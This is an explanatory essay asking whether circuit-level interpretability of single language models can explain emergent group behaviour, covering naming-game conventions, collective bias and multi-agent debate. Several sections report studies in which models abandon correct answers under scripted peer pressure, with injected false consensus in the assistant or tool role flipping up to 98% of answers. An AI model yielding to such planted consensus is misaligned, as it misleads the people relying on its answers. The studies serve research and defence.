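# Can circuit-level explanations of single models account for the emergent behaviour of groups of models?

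## What the question asks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's outputs by finding the internal parts that produce them. Nearly all of its results concern one network at a time, but groups of networks can behave in ways that no member does alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had the language model Llama-3.1-70B choose between the letters Q and M ten thousand times with no history to go on. It chose M 5,079 times, a result that a fair coin could easily produce. They then repeatedly paired 24 copies of the model at random and gave points to any pair that chose the same letter. In all 40 runs, the whole group settled on M.

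The question is whether an explanation of the single model, however good, would also account for that result. This has some practical importance because companies now run models in teams. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, observed in 2026 that most safety research had studied one agent at a time.

### Models, agents and circuits

A language model is a neural network that continues text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works for non-experts. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these lists. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and other components transform the list at each position separately. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The last layer produces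 a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run uses only the text and the model's fixed weights.

An agent is a language model, with its prompt and memory, that acts repeatedly and sees what others did. The memory in the letter game is a plain-text record of the last few rounds, which software pastes into the prompt. An agent's response function is the probability of each action given everything in that prompt. For a game this simple, one can write down the whole function. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) did this for a similar game with two words and a memory of up to five encounters. Each encounter has four possible outcomes, so there are 1,365 possible histories, and the response function is a table with one probability for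 each. Simulated agents that drew their choices from the table behaved much like the models.

Interpretability researchers try to explain where such a table comes from. Their two basic terms come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of an image-recognition network. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that stands for a recognisable concept, such as a curve, which a family of neurons detects at different orientations. A circuit is a set of connected components inside one network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as assembling a curve detector out of simpler line detectors. Olah and colleagues presented these claims as speculative, and they had already found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Because of such neurons, many researchers looked for features in learned combinations of neurons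 instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that single neurons give descriptions just as sparse, so the right unit is still an open question. The argument about groups doesn't depend on which unit is right, provided that some unit gives a faithful account of the model.

A small circuit illustrates this. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model tends to continue with "sat on the mat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this behaviour to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the activation of the next token, so the activation at "sat" contains information about "cat". The second, the induction head, matches the current token ("cat") against this copied information, attends to "sat", and raises the probability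 of "sat" as the next token. This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "sat" and the second "cat" have no information in common until the first head has copied it. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that this circuit might explain most of a model's use of earlier text. They had causal evidence for this in small models and mainly correlational evidence in large ones. However, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models and found that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on a different kind of head, though many of those heads begin training as induction heads.

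The standard causal test for claims like these is activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see which parts cause an output. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Paris answer in the Colosseum prompt. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere. For induction heads, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a corrupted prompt in which the earlier occurrence no longer matches. The experimenter copies a state from the intact run into the corrupted one and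 checks whether this restores the prediction.

Patching measures the effect of one part while the rest of the network runs as usual, and that effect may differ once another part has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot detect this, so adding up separately measured parts is already a problem within a single model. They tested for such a difference directly on two linked heads in a well-studied circuit of the small model GPT-2. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This is reassuring for that pair of heads, but they treat the result as exploratory.

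### Four links from circuit to group

Someone who expects circuits to account for groups is relying, usually without spelling it out, on a chain of four links:

1. Circuits fix how one agent responds. Given the prompt, the computation inside the network settles the probability of Q and of M.
2. Responses and the rules of contact fix what happens in each encounter. The rules settle which two agents meet and what each one sees, and the two response functions then give the odds of every pair of letters.
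3. Encounters fix the course of the population, since each encounter rewrites two memories and those memories go into later prompts.
4. The course of the population fixes the group property. Once we know what all 24 agents play over time, finding out whether they agree is a matter of counting.

"Fix" has to mean "fix the probability of" here, because software draws each choice at random and the same agents under the same rules can go through different histories. The word "circuits" is also imprecise. The whole network produces the agent's responses, but a circuit that researchers have found and described is a simplified piece of that network and may reproduce those responses only roughly.

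### Determining, predicting and explaining

"Account for" can mean that the parts determine the group behaviour, that they let us predict it, or that they explain it. In the letter game, the parts clearly determine the group behaviour. The game is a computer program with no leader and no instruction to agree as a group, and the prompt does not mention that a group exists. Only the response function, the random pairing and the empty starting memories go into it, so they determine the odds of ending on M.

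Predicting the winner is harder. The opening choices alone suggest that M and Q will win equally often. In round two, the model picks M 48.7% of the time, averaged over the four possible histories. This lean toward Q is not statistically significant, but Ashery and colleagues note that a forecast based on that round would name the wrong winner. A lean toward M appears only in the third round, at 56.3%. Someone who had carefully measured the first two rounds would still have failed to predict the outcome, even though its causes were the same all along.

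Someone could object that two rounds are too few and that a real understanding of the agent would do better. I think the published response table shows how high the standard for "real understanding" would have to be.

In round two the model nearly always plays the letter its partner played last, with a probability between 95.1% and 99.7% depending on the history. In round three the model is still more likely than not to follow this rule in seven of the eight most common histories. A researcher who found a circuit for copying the partner's last letter would, by ordinary standards, have a good explanation of this agent. But if agents followed the rule exactly, an agent about to play Q and one about to play M would swap letters whenever they met. The number of agents on each letter would then stay the same after the opening choices, and the group would never move toward agreement.

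The real groups must therefore end up at M because of the ways agents depart from copying, which a simplified account of the circuit would tend to leave out. One such departure appears in round three. An agent that played M against Q, and then Q against M, picks M 84.8% of the time. If the two letters are swapped throughout that history, the agent picks Q only 45.1% of the time.

Explaining an outcome is different from predicting it. If someone loads the complete response table into a simulation and gets M every time, the prediction is perfect, but we still don't know why M wins, which entries in the table matter, or what change would make Q win instead. Ashery and colleagues explain the result by properties of the group: more of its possible states lead to agreement on M than on Q, and agreement on M is harder to disturb. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another model with no initial preference,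 ended on M in 26 runs and on Q in 14, so even a correct explanation of why M has the advantage would not tell us where the next group will end up.

### What a single-model account leaves out

A complete description of one model, including every weight, is not enough to determine how a group of models will behave. That also depends on four facts from outside the model: which agents meet, what each agent sees of the others, how much of the past stays in its prompt, and what state each agent starts in. In the letter game, agents are paired at random, each sees the points and both its own and its partner's choices, and each agent's memory covers five rounds and starts empty.

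These facts can decide the result. Of 40 groups of Llama-2-70B agents that began with empty memories, 36 settled on M. When Ashery and colleagues started groups of the same model in full agreement on Q, the groups stayed on Q. The number of agents also matters. Flint and colleagues report that a single Llama 3.1 agent, offered the words "straight" and "gay", leans toward "straight", but that only groups of six or more lean toward "gay". Groups of four and six use the same model, so a difference in circuits could not explain their different outcomes.

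Reductionists can accept that the explanation needs facts that are nowhere inside the model. Olah and colleagues' definition of a circuit already includes the weighted connections between features, and nobody takes the wiring between two attention heads as evidence against explaining a network by its parts. The reductionist claim about groups is likewise that the parts *and their arrangement* suffice. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, write the two as separate functions. Each agent has a function that turns what it receives from others and what it observes of its surroundings into a new internal state. Another function takes the internal states of all the agents and determines what each one receives next. Neither function needs a term for a convention or a consensus. Reductionism would have a serious problem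 if we could not say what an agent will do without citing some fact about the group that made no difference to what that agent saw.

The second function has a complication, though, because what an agent sees depends on what all the others have been doing. The group therefore determines which of the 1,365 histories are common and which almost never occur. A researcher studying one model in isolation has to choose the prompts, and cannot tell from the model's internals which ones the group will produce.

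Researchers divide roughly by how important they think this is. On the reductionist side, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, propose tracing group failures to particular attention heads, neurons and features, following information as it passes from agent to agent. On the interactionist side, Ferrarotti and colleagues hold that collective behaviour depends jointly on what agents bring from training and on their social situation, and that studying it requires its own theories and methods.

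## From circuits to how one agent responds to others

If circuits determine how an agent responds to its peers, an experimenter should be able to change the response by changing the right activations, and someone who understands those activations should be able to predict the response. Experiments published in 2026 changed responses this way in several small models, but nobody has predicted a response from an understanding of the activations.

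Agents also change their answers for reasons unrelated to peers, so a study of peer influence needs a baseline. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and repeated the questions on which the copies disagreed. Even when the copies learned nothing about each other's answers, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer once the agent saw what its peers had chosen. The rate of change without peer information ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. Researchers looking for the circuit behind a changed answer therefore first need to establish that peers influenced the change.

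### How a wrong jury changes an answer

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) reduced this problem by using only questions that their model answered correctly, with a probability above 80%, when the prompt contained no other models' answers. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and the 400 questions covered history, government and philosophy. One asked what Kant thought could be called good without qualification, and the model correctly chose "a good will". They then added short arguments for a wrong answer, such as "right action", which three other models had been told to write, and a closing statement that all three agreed. With these additions, the model changed its answer on 75.75% of the questions.

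That figure is an internal measurement that stands in for the letter the model would have written. The prompt ended with the words "The correct answer is (", and Kumarappan and Mujoo counted a flip when the activation at layer 25 was closer to the typical activation for the wrong answer than to the typical activation for the right one.

Most of the effect came from the claim of agreement. Without the closing line and the names of the models, the same arguments flipped 35.75% of the answers, less than the 44% flipped by a single user insisting on the wrong answer. Restoring the closing line raised the figure to 81%. The claim also worked better when it matched the number of arguments shown. After three arguments, "3 out of 3 sources" worked on 82.25% of the questions and "100 out of 100 sources" on 64.75%.

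A chat model's prompt labels each passage with a role, which marks it as coming from the user, the model itself (the assistant role) or an outside tool. The jury described so far appeared in the user's message. When the experimenters presented the same text as the model's own earlier output, the flip rate rose to 97.75%, and when they presented it as a tool's output, the rate rose to 98%. Deliberately weak arguments worked on 30.25% of the questions when placed in the user's message and on 93% when placed in the assistant role.

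To find where in the network this happens, Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching. They ran each question once alone and once with the jury. Adding the jury lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 76 percentage points. They then repeated the jury run, but at one layer they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the run without the jury. At layers 10 to 12 this made no difference. At layer 14 it recovered 29 of the 76 points, and at layer 16 it recovered 67. From layer 18 onward it recovered 96.8% of the loss.

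The early failures show that later layers reintroduce the jury's influence after the patch has removed it. The success at layer 18 shows that the influence is fully present by then. The model produces its answer from the activation at the last token, so copying that whole activation near the end of the network also copies the right answer, which makes the 96.8% less remarkable than it sounds. The main finding is that the change takes place within about five layers. Mistral-7B, a model from another company, showed the same window.

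Next they patched the two kinds of component separately. At layer 17, patching the output of the attention heads alone recovered about 55 points, while patching the output of the other components recovered nothing. The jury's words could reach the last token only through attention, and the experiment shows in which layers this happens. It does not show which heads are responsible, because the patch replaced the output of all the heads in a layer at once. Kumarappan and Mujoo have therefore found the region where a circuit should lie, though they call the result itself a circuit.

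In that region, the jury might switch on features for going along with others, or it might turn down the features that normally lead to the right answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo examined this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. On 50 questions, restoring the usual values of the features that the jury had turned down lowered the probability of the planted answer by 15.6 points. Doing the same for the features that the jury had turned up lowered it by only 2.3 points. They conclude that pressure suppresses ordinary reasoning and does not activate a dedicated circuit for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy.

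The direction of this result is clear, but the features account for little of the lost accuracy. Resetting both groups together raised the probability of the correct answer by 3.5 points, and most of the probability taken from the planted answer went to the other two wrong answers. The dictionary also describes layer 19, which is just after the window in which the damage occurs. Its labels are uncertain because only one of four features labelled as signals of consensus responded to a statement of consensus outside the full jury prompt.

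Many researchers had blamed sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training that rewards answers people like. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with their tuned versions. Across four model families and three kinds of jury, the base model flipped at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the clearest example, a jury in the assistant role flipped the base Qwen model on 92% of the questions and the tuned one on 37.9%, so tuning seems to have reduced a weakness that the base model already had.

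When one of the three jurors dissented and argued for the correct answer, the flip rate fell from 75.75% to 5.25% in the user's message, from 97.75% to 24.5% in the assistant role, and from 97.75% to 44.25% in the tool role. Stating disagreement without an argument produced 80 to 90% of this reduction. Patching linked the effect to the same window, layers 14 to 18. Copying activations from the run with a dissenter into those layers of the run with a unanimous jury raised the probability of the correct answer from 18% to 60%. The reverse copy lowered it from 84% to 60%.

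This is good causal evidence for the first link, but it comes from a model that read a fixed script and had to answer with a single letter.

### Three agents that read each other

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate, and measured both what happened inside one copy as it read the others' responses and what happened to the group. Each copy first answered alone. In every later round, it answered again after receiving the question, its own last response and the other two copies' responses. In a control condition called reflection, the copies went through the same rounds without seeing each other's responses. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgement and safety.

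Batra and colleagues took the responses in which an agent changed its answer, removed its written reasoning, and forced it to answer immediately after reading the round's message. In Qwen, 65.4% of the changes made during debate still occurred without the reasoning, compared with 22.3% of those made during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% in Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% in Gemma. In Qwen, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length preserved the gap between debate and reflection, while replacing it with reasoning from a different question nearly eliminated the gap.

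An agent's written reasons are therefore often a poor guide to why it changed its answer, which is a strong reason to look at activations. But between a third and a half of the changes were not yet settled when the agent finished reading. Those changes depend on text the model has yet to write, with each token sampled at random, so patching the run that produces a single letter would miss much of the process.

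Batra and colleagues measured a message's influence by how much it shifted the log-odds of the peer's answer against the agent's previous one. In Qwen, the peer's reasoning without its final answer shifted the log-odds by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. The answer alone shifted them by 0.59, a factor of about 1.8. In Qwen, the two effects added up to the effect of the full message. Their sum was smaller than the full effect in Llama and larger in Gemma, so the two parts of a message do not combine the same way in every model.

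The supposed source of a message also mattered. Labelling a peer's text as the agent's own previous response, without changing a word, multiplied the odds in its favour by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Describing the peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record had more effect than describing it as a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public. In Qwen, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, could tell whether the peer was described as a professor, although this description hardly affected the answer. Any probe, including those that other researchers have trained to detect collusion between agents, can find information that the model does not use.

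To trace how the peers' influence travels through the network, Batra and colleagues used attention knockout, which prevents chosen positions from attending to the peers' messages. Applying it to every position after the messages, at every attention layer, removed 132% of the peers' influence in Llama and 117% in Gemma. Figures above 100% mean that blocking the messages had more effect than replacing them with filler, and Batra and colleagues interpret them as removal of all the influence. In Qwen, the same procedure removed 80%. Only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use ordinary attention. The others carry earlier text forward in a running summary, which attention knockout cannot block.

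Blocking only the position where the model gives its answer removed less than half of the influence. Most of the influence first reaches positions between the messages and the answer, and the model then passes it on to the answer. Patching the last token, as in the jury experiment, shows when the influence arrives at that token but does not trace these earlier steps.

### From one reader to a group of three

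For Qwen and Gemma, three rounds of debate among three agents were about one percentage point more accurate than a simple majority vote on their initial answers, while Llama showed no clear gain. Compared with reflection, debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones. Batra and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent voters:

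n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The three agents count as three voters if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). A correlation of 0.90 gives 3 / 2.8, or about 1.07 voters.

On questions where the agents had at first disagreed, a group was worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection. By then, 94 to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with roughly 36% of the reflecting groups. When the value is near one, counting the group's votes gives an observer hardly more information than asking one agent. The group is not necessarily wrong most of the time, since agents that are all correct together are also correlated.

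Batra and colleagues report this loss of independence alongside their internal findings about attention, but do not derive it from them. A derivation would start with the probability that a reader switches, for each combination of messages it might receive. It would then apply those probabilities to all three agents, update their prompts, repeat this for twelve rounds and compare the predicted ρ with the observed one. The internal experiments measured average shifts in log-odds, mostly from the first round of debate, which are not enough to determine the switching probabilities.

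Blocking attention to peers in all three agents at once would not fill this gap, because in Llama and Gemma it would amount to stopping communication, and the reflection condition already shows how the agents behave without it.

Some of the group result follows loosely from what single readers do. In a group of three that splits two to one, the agent in the minority faces a unanimous pair, while each agent in the majority has one ally. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that unanimity is what moves a reader and that one ally nearly cancels its effect, at least for a jury in the user's message. The initial majority should therefore win most of the time. In the groups that Batra and colleagues followed from a two-to-one split to unanimity, it won in 73 to 83% of cases.

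The sizes of the effects carry over less easily to groups. A peer's message shifted Gemma's log-odds by 5.23 on average and Qwen's by 1.95, yet after three rounds, across all the questions with a known answer, groups of either model were worth 1.07 voters. Someone who knew only the log-odds shifts would probably have predicted a difference between the groups. One possible reason there was none is that once a shift is large enough to change an answer, a larger shift has no further effect. Another is that agents agree on easy questions whatever they read.

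### Agents that give in but keep the premise

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may still have the information behind its own. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The agent first answers alone. Scripted peers then all give an answer taken from a different fact, such as Rome. Nobody mentions Spain, so if "Spain" can be read from the activations just as the agent answers "Rome", the model must still be computing it.

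Ni and Zou read the activations with the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation in a middle layer into the words it would tend to produce later. It does this by averaging, over many texts, how changes at that layer affect the final one. They measured how often the original premise appeared among the lens's 100 top-ranked tokens and subtracted how often an unrelated control did. A score of zero means no trace of the premise beyond chance, and a score of one means the premise always appeared and the control never did. They repeated the test with the agent's own earlier answer hidden from the prompt. The scores below are for agents that gave in to three peers.

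| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Reading of the premise | Gave in, own answer hidden | Reading of the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the earlier answer was visible, the premise was clearly present in three of the four models and almost absent in Llama. All four models retained the premise when that answer was hidden, so they could not simply have been copying it from there. In three of the models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital, so the evidence for those models comes from questions about birthplaces and universities.

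It is less certain whether the retained premise affects an agent's answer. Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the premise in agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama, even though the premise was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model. These tests were exploratory, and Ni and Zou chose the best intervention strength after seeing the results.

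They also published what failed. They first planned to read the agent's private answer directly, as a multiple-choice letter. To check the method, they instructed agents to report a letter regardless of their own view, and the method never ranked the agent's own letter first in 1,000 cases. They never ran a planned test on questions about people because it failed its preliminary checks. In free debates, replacing the agents' stated votes with the answers read from their activations did not reliably improve accuracy.

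A low reading is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator dictated the answer, the premise almost vanished from three of the models, presumably because an agent that is told what to say doesn't need to work anything out. Llama's 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that Llama had abandoned its premise. Ni and Zou also used an older version of the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions add a great deal of noise to the lens's average, and they have built a version that discards most of this noise and recovers intermediate steps more reliably.

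A retained premise has a limited role in a group that communicates in text. The other agents see only "Rome", and the agent itself starts its next turn from the text in its prompt, so it would have to compute Spain again. The premise can affect the group only by changing what some agent later writes, and a complete response function would already include that effect. Identifying the premise is still useful as a warning that two agents with the same stated answer may react differently when the prompt changes.

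The table contains a large example of such a change. Hiding one line of the agent's own history raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%, and lowered it in Llama from 90% to 71%. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, but the prompt kept a different amount of history, which the group's designer decides.

### How complete circuit accounts are

All these studies explain selected parts of a model's behaviour. A derivation would need a fuller account, which Anthropic's interpretability team pursued for years. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's original aim as fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable components and working out how they interact. A complete account had proved difficult to obtain, and in December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had moved toward work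 that could help with safety within about 18 months.

Lindsey also argues that internal analysis is becoming more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Lindsey's team is focusing on monitoring activations for misbehaviour and finding the causes of particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to a pragmatic approach.

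*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines a single agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, carrying out tasks on live websites. The model was supposed to choose each action from a list of what the page allowed, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

A probe on the last token of the prompt could detect these errors before the model had written anything, scoring a faulty case higher than a valid one about 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along a direction found by a similar probe corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. Aghzal and colleagues had little success finding the parts of the model responsible. Their best intervention on chosen attention heads and other components corrected only 8.9% of the errors. The successful direction also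 lost much of its effect when they presented the same list of actions in a different format.

They trace the difficulty to two assumptions behind standard circuit methods. The first is that a small, stable set of components and input positions produces the behaviour. Here the source varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover that element from its own history when the experimenters corrupted the list. The second assumption is that researchers can compare two runs that differ in only one controlled respect. On a live website, each action changes the page and lengthens the history, so runs that began alike soon differed too much to compare.

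A group of agents presents the same obstacle, because each message changes the prompts that follow. Kumarappan and Mujoo could patch cleanly because their jury was scripted and their experiment lasted one turn.

### Locating a cause and deriving a response

Even if the window in layers 14 to 18 is exactly right, we cannot tell from it how often a reader will give in. Kumarappan and Mujoo varied the number of wrong jurors out of four. With three wrong, the jury flipped 12.75% of the answers when it appeared in the user's message and 60.25% when it appeared in the assistant role. In the user's message, the rate jumped to 80.25% only when all four were wrong. They propose that one mechanism works with two thresholds, unanimity in the user's message and a clear majority in the assistant role.

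That may well be true, but the thresholds come from the flip rates. In support, Kumarappan and Mujoo repeated the patching for each combination of role and jury, and it recovered more where the jury had done more damage. Patching can only undo damage the jury did, so this pattern would appear whatever set the thresholds. Nothing yet known about the attention heads in those layers would have let anyone predict that three wrong jurors out of four are enough in one role but not in the other.

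The difference would matter a great deal to a group. In a group of five agents where three hold a wrong answer and two hold the right one, each of the two sees three wrong peers and one ally. If real peers had the same effect as the scripted jury, and the two agents responded independently, the chance that both would give in during one round would be 0.1275², or about 1.6%, when messages arrive in the user role, and 0.6025², or about 36%, when they arrive in the assistant role. A circuit-level account that could not predict this chance could not predict the group's outcome either.

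Even the shape of the curve is uncertain. When Kumarappan and Mujoo removed the words "The correct answer is (" from the end of the prompt and refitted their measure, the sharp jump in the user role became a slope. The flip rate was 8% with no wrong jurors, then 20%, 24%, 36% and 68% as the number rose to four. Refitting the measure on 2,000 questions instead of 400 changed the rates with zero and four wrong jurors to 38.5% and 49.25%. It is therefore unclear whether this model flips only when its peers are unanimous or becomes a little more likely to flip with each additional peer, and the two patterns could send a group in different directions.

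Models also differ in how easily peers change their answers, which adds to the problem. The original three-member jury flipped 87.2% of Mistral's answers, 75.8% of Llama's, 15.2% of Gemma's and 8.3% of Qwen's. Mistral and Llama differ by 11 points even though they share the same window of layers. Adding peers does not always increase their influence. In the experiment by Ni and Zou, Gemma conformed to three peers in 25% of cases but to five in only 8%.

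Kumarappan and Mujoo came closest to predicting an agent's response from its internals. They trained a probe to recognise, from the activations, cases that would end in a flip. At layer 13, before the damage begins, the probe ranked a case that would flip above one that would not 92.5% of the time when they pooled four kinds of jury, and 82.1% of the time for the original jury alone. Some of the higher score may come from recognising the kind of jury, since two of the four kinds flipped nearly every answer. The probe works only after the model has processed the actual prompt through layer 13, so it is useful for monitoring a running agent but cannot predict how the agent would respond to prompts it has not yet received.

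Locating a cause is useful even without the full response function. Kumarappan and Mujoo, for example, recommend building a dissenter into groups of agents, and their patching gives a reason to expect this to work across roles. Explanations in biology also rarely cover every possible response, so a defender of circuits could fairly object that requiring the full function asks too much. But the second link in the chain takes the response function as its input, and a partial function can mislead as badly as the copying rule did in the letter game.

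All of the internal evidence also comes from models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers cannot examine the internals of the strongest models, and Hao and colleagues could study GPT-4o only through its answers. The experiments cover few situations. The jury experiment used questions that the model already answered with confidence, whereas a real group is most likely to argue over questions its members are unsure about.

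For now, researchers who want to know what a population of agents will do measure the response function from outside, by giving one agent many different histories and counting its choices.

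## From one agent's responses to a large population

People often act differently in a laboratory than outside it, but a language model given the same prompt behaves the same in a test as in a population, as Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. So if researchers measure one agent's response to every prompt that could occur in a group, and know the rules for which agents meet, they should be able to predict what the group will do. This is easiest to try with copies of a single model in a well-mixed population, where each agent is equally likely to meet any other.

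### Conventions among unbiased agents

The letter game is a version of the naming game, a standard model of how a population comes to share a word without anyone imposing it. In its minimal form, each agent is a few lines of code that keep a list of words. When two agents meet, one says a random word from its list. If the listener has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list. The population ends up with one shared word. Which word that is will be random if the agents have no preference, but even a small preference for one word is enough to make it win.

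Ashery and colleagues compared this minimal model with groups of 24 language-model agents that chose among ten letters. The real groups reached agreement about as fast as the minimal model predicted, and with three of the four language models they did so by the fifteenth round. But some letters won far more often than others in the real groups, whereas the minimal model gives every letter the same chance. This happened even with Llama-2-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents had no significant preference among the letters before they had any history.

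The training that turns a base model into an assistant doesn't seem to cause this collective bias. Ashery and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1, using two random strings in place of letters. It chose one of the strings 50.6% of the time with an empty memory and 63.0% after a single encounter.

They also tested how stable a group's agreement on a letter was by adding agents that always played the other letter. In groups of 48 Llama-3-70B agents, one such agent was enough to overturn agreement on Q, but it took six to overturn agreement on M. Groups of 24 Llama-2-70B agents abandoned Q only when 11 agents always played M, and abandoned M only when 16 always played Q. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on Q switched to M without any such agents.

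Barrie and Törnberg have criticised the claim that these conventions are emergent. They argue that agreement is trivial, because an agent that has just succeeded with a word will repeat it, and that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. The experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that repeating a successful word helps a pair that keeps meeting, but in a population different pairs succeed with different words, so agents that stuck to their first success would prevent general agreement. When they asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, every model said one.

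We cannot easily rule out that training data shaped the responses, but this matters little for whether single-agent explanations can account for groups, because anything the model learned about such games is already part of how it responds to each history. We can still ask whether the group's behaviour follows from those responses.

### Simulating a group from one agent's table

Flint and colleagues tested this with the response table described earlier. Their prompt requires the agent to state its word first and its reason afterwards, so the choice always comes at a known position in the output, before any written reasoning. At that position the model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. They took the scores of the two allowed words, w₁ and w₂, and converted them into the probability of playing the first word:

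q = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Flint and colleagues set it to 0.5. If one of two words scores 1 higher than the other, the model picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. The table therefore depends on this software setting as well as on the network, although they found the same group phenomena at other temperatures.

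They needed one value of q for each memory state, meaning each history an agent could have. With four possible outcomes per encounter, the number of states for a memory of up to H encounters, counting the empty memory, is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^H = (4^(H+1) − 1) / 3

With H = 5, this gives the 1,365 states mentioned earlier.

The simulation then needs no language model. It picks two agents at random, looks up q for each and draws their words. It adds both words to each agent's memory, deletes the oldest encounter if the memory is full, and picks another pair. A run ends when at least 98% of recent encounters are matches, or after 1,000 rounds. Each round has as many encounters as there are agents.

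To check the table, Flint and colleagues had Microsoft's Phi-4 model write out its answers 1,000 times for each of the 64 possible histories of three encounters. The frequencies differed significantly from the table in 4 of the 64 cases, and chance alone would produce about three at the 5% level they used. They also ran groups of real models for three combinations of model and word pair, and the simulations closely matched how often each word won. The study covers 44 combinations, so most of its group results come only from simulation. There is no obvious reason the others would behave differently, since the method of reading the table is the same.

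### A toy population

An imaginary population with a much smaller table shows how a group can come to favour a word that its members don't prefer at the start. Suppose each agent remembers only the last word it heard, A or B. With an empty memory, it says A half the time. If it last heard B, it says A with probability 0.10, and if it last heard A, it says B with probability 0.05.

In the first round, half the agents say A. Half of them therefore go into the second round having heard A and half having heard B, and the share saying A becomes

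0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.525

Repeating the calculation gives 54.6% in the third round and 63.4% in the eleventh. The share saying A settles at two thirds, where the two kinds of switch balance. At that point, 5% of the two thirds who last heard A say B, and 10% of the one third who last heard B say A, so each group of switchers is one thirtieth of the population.

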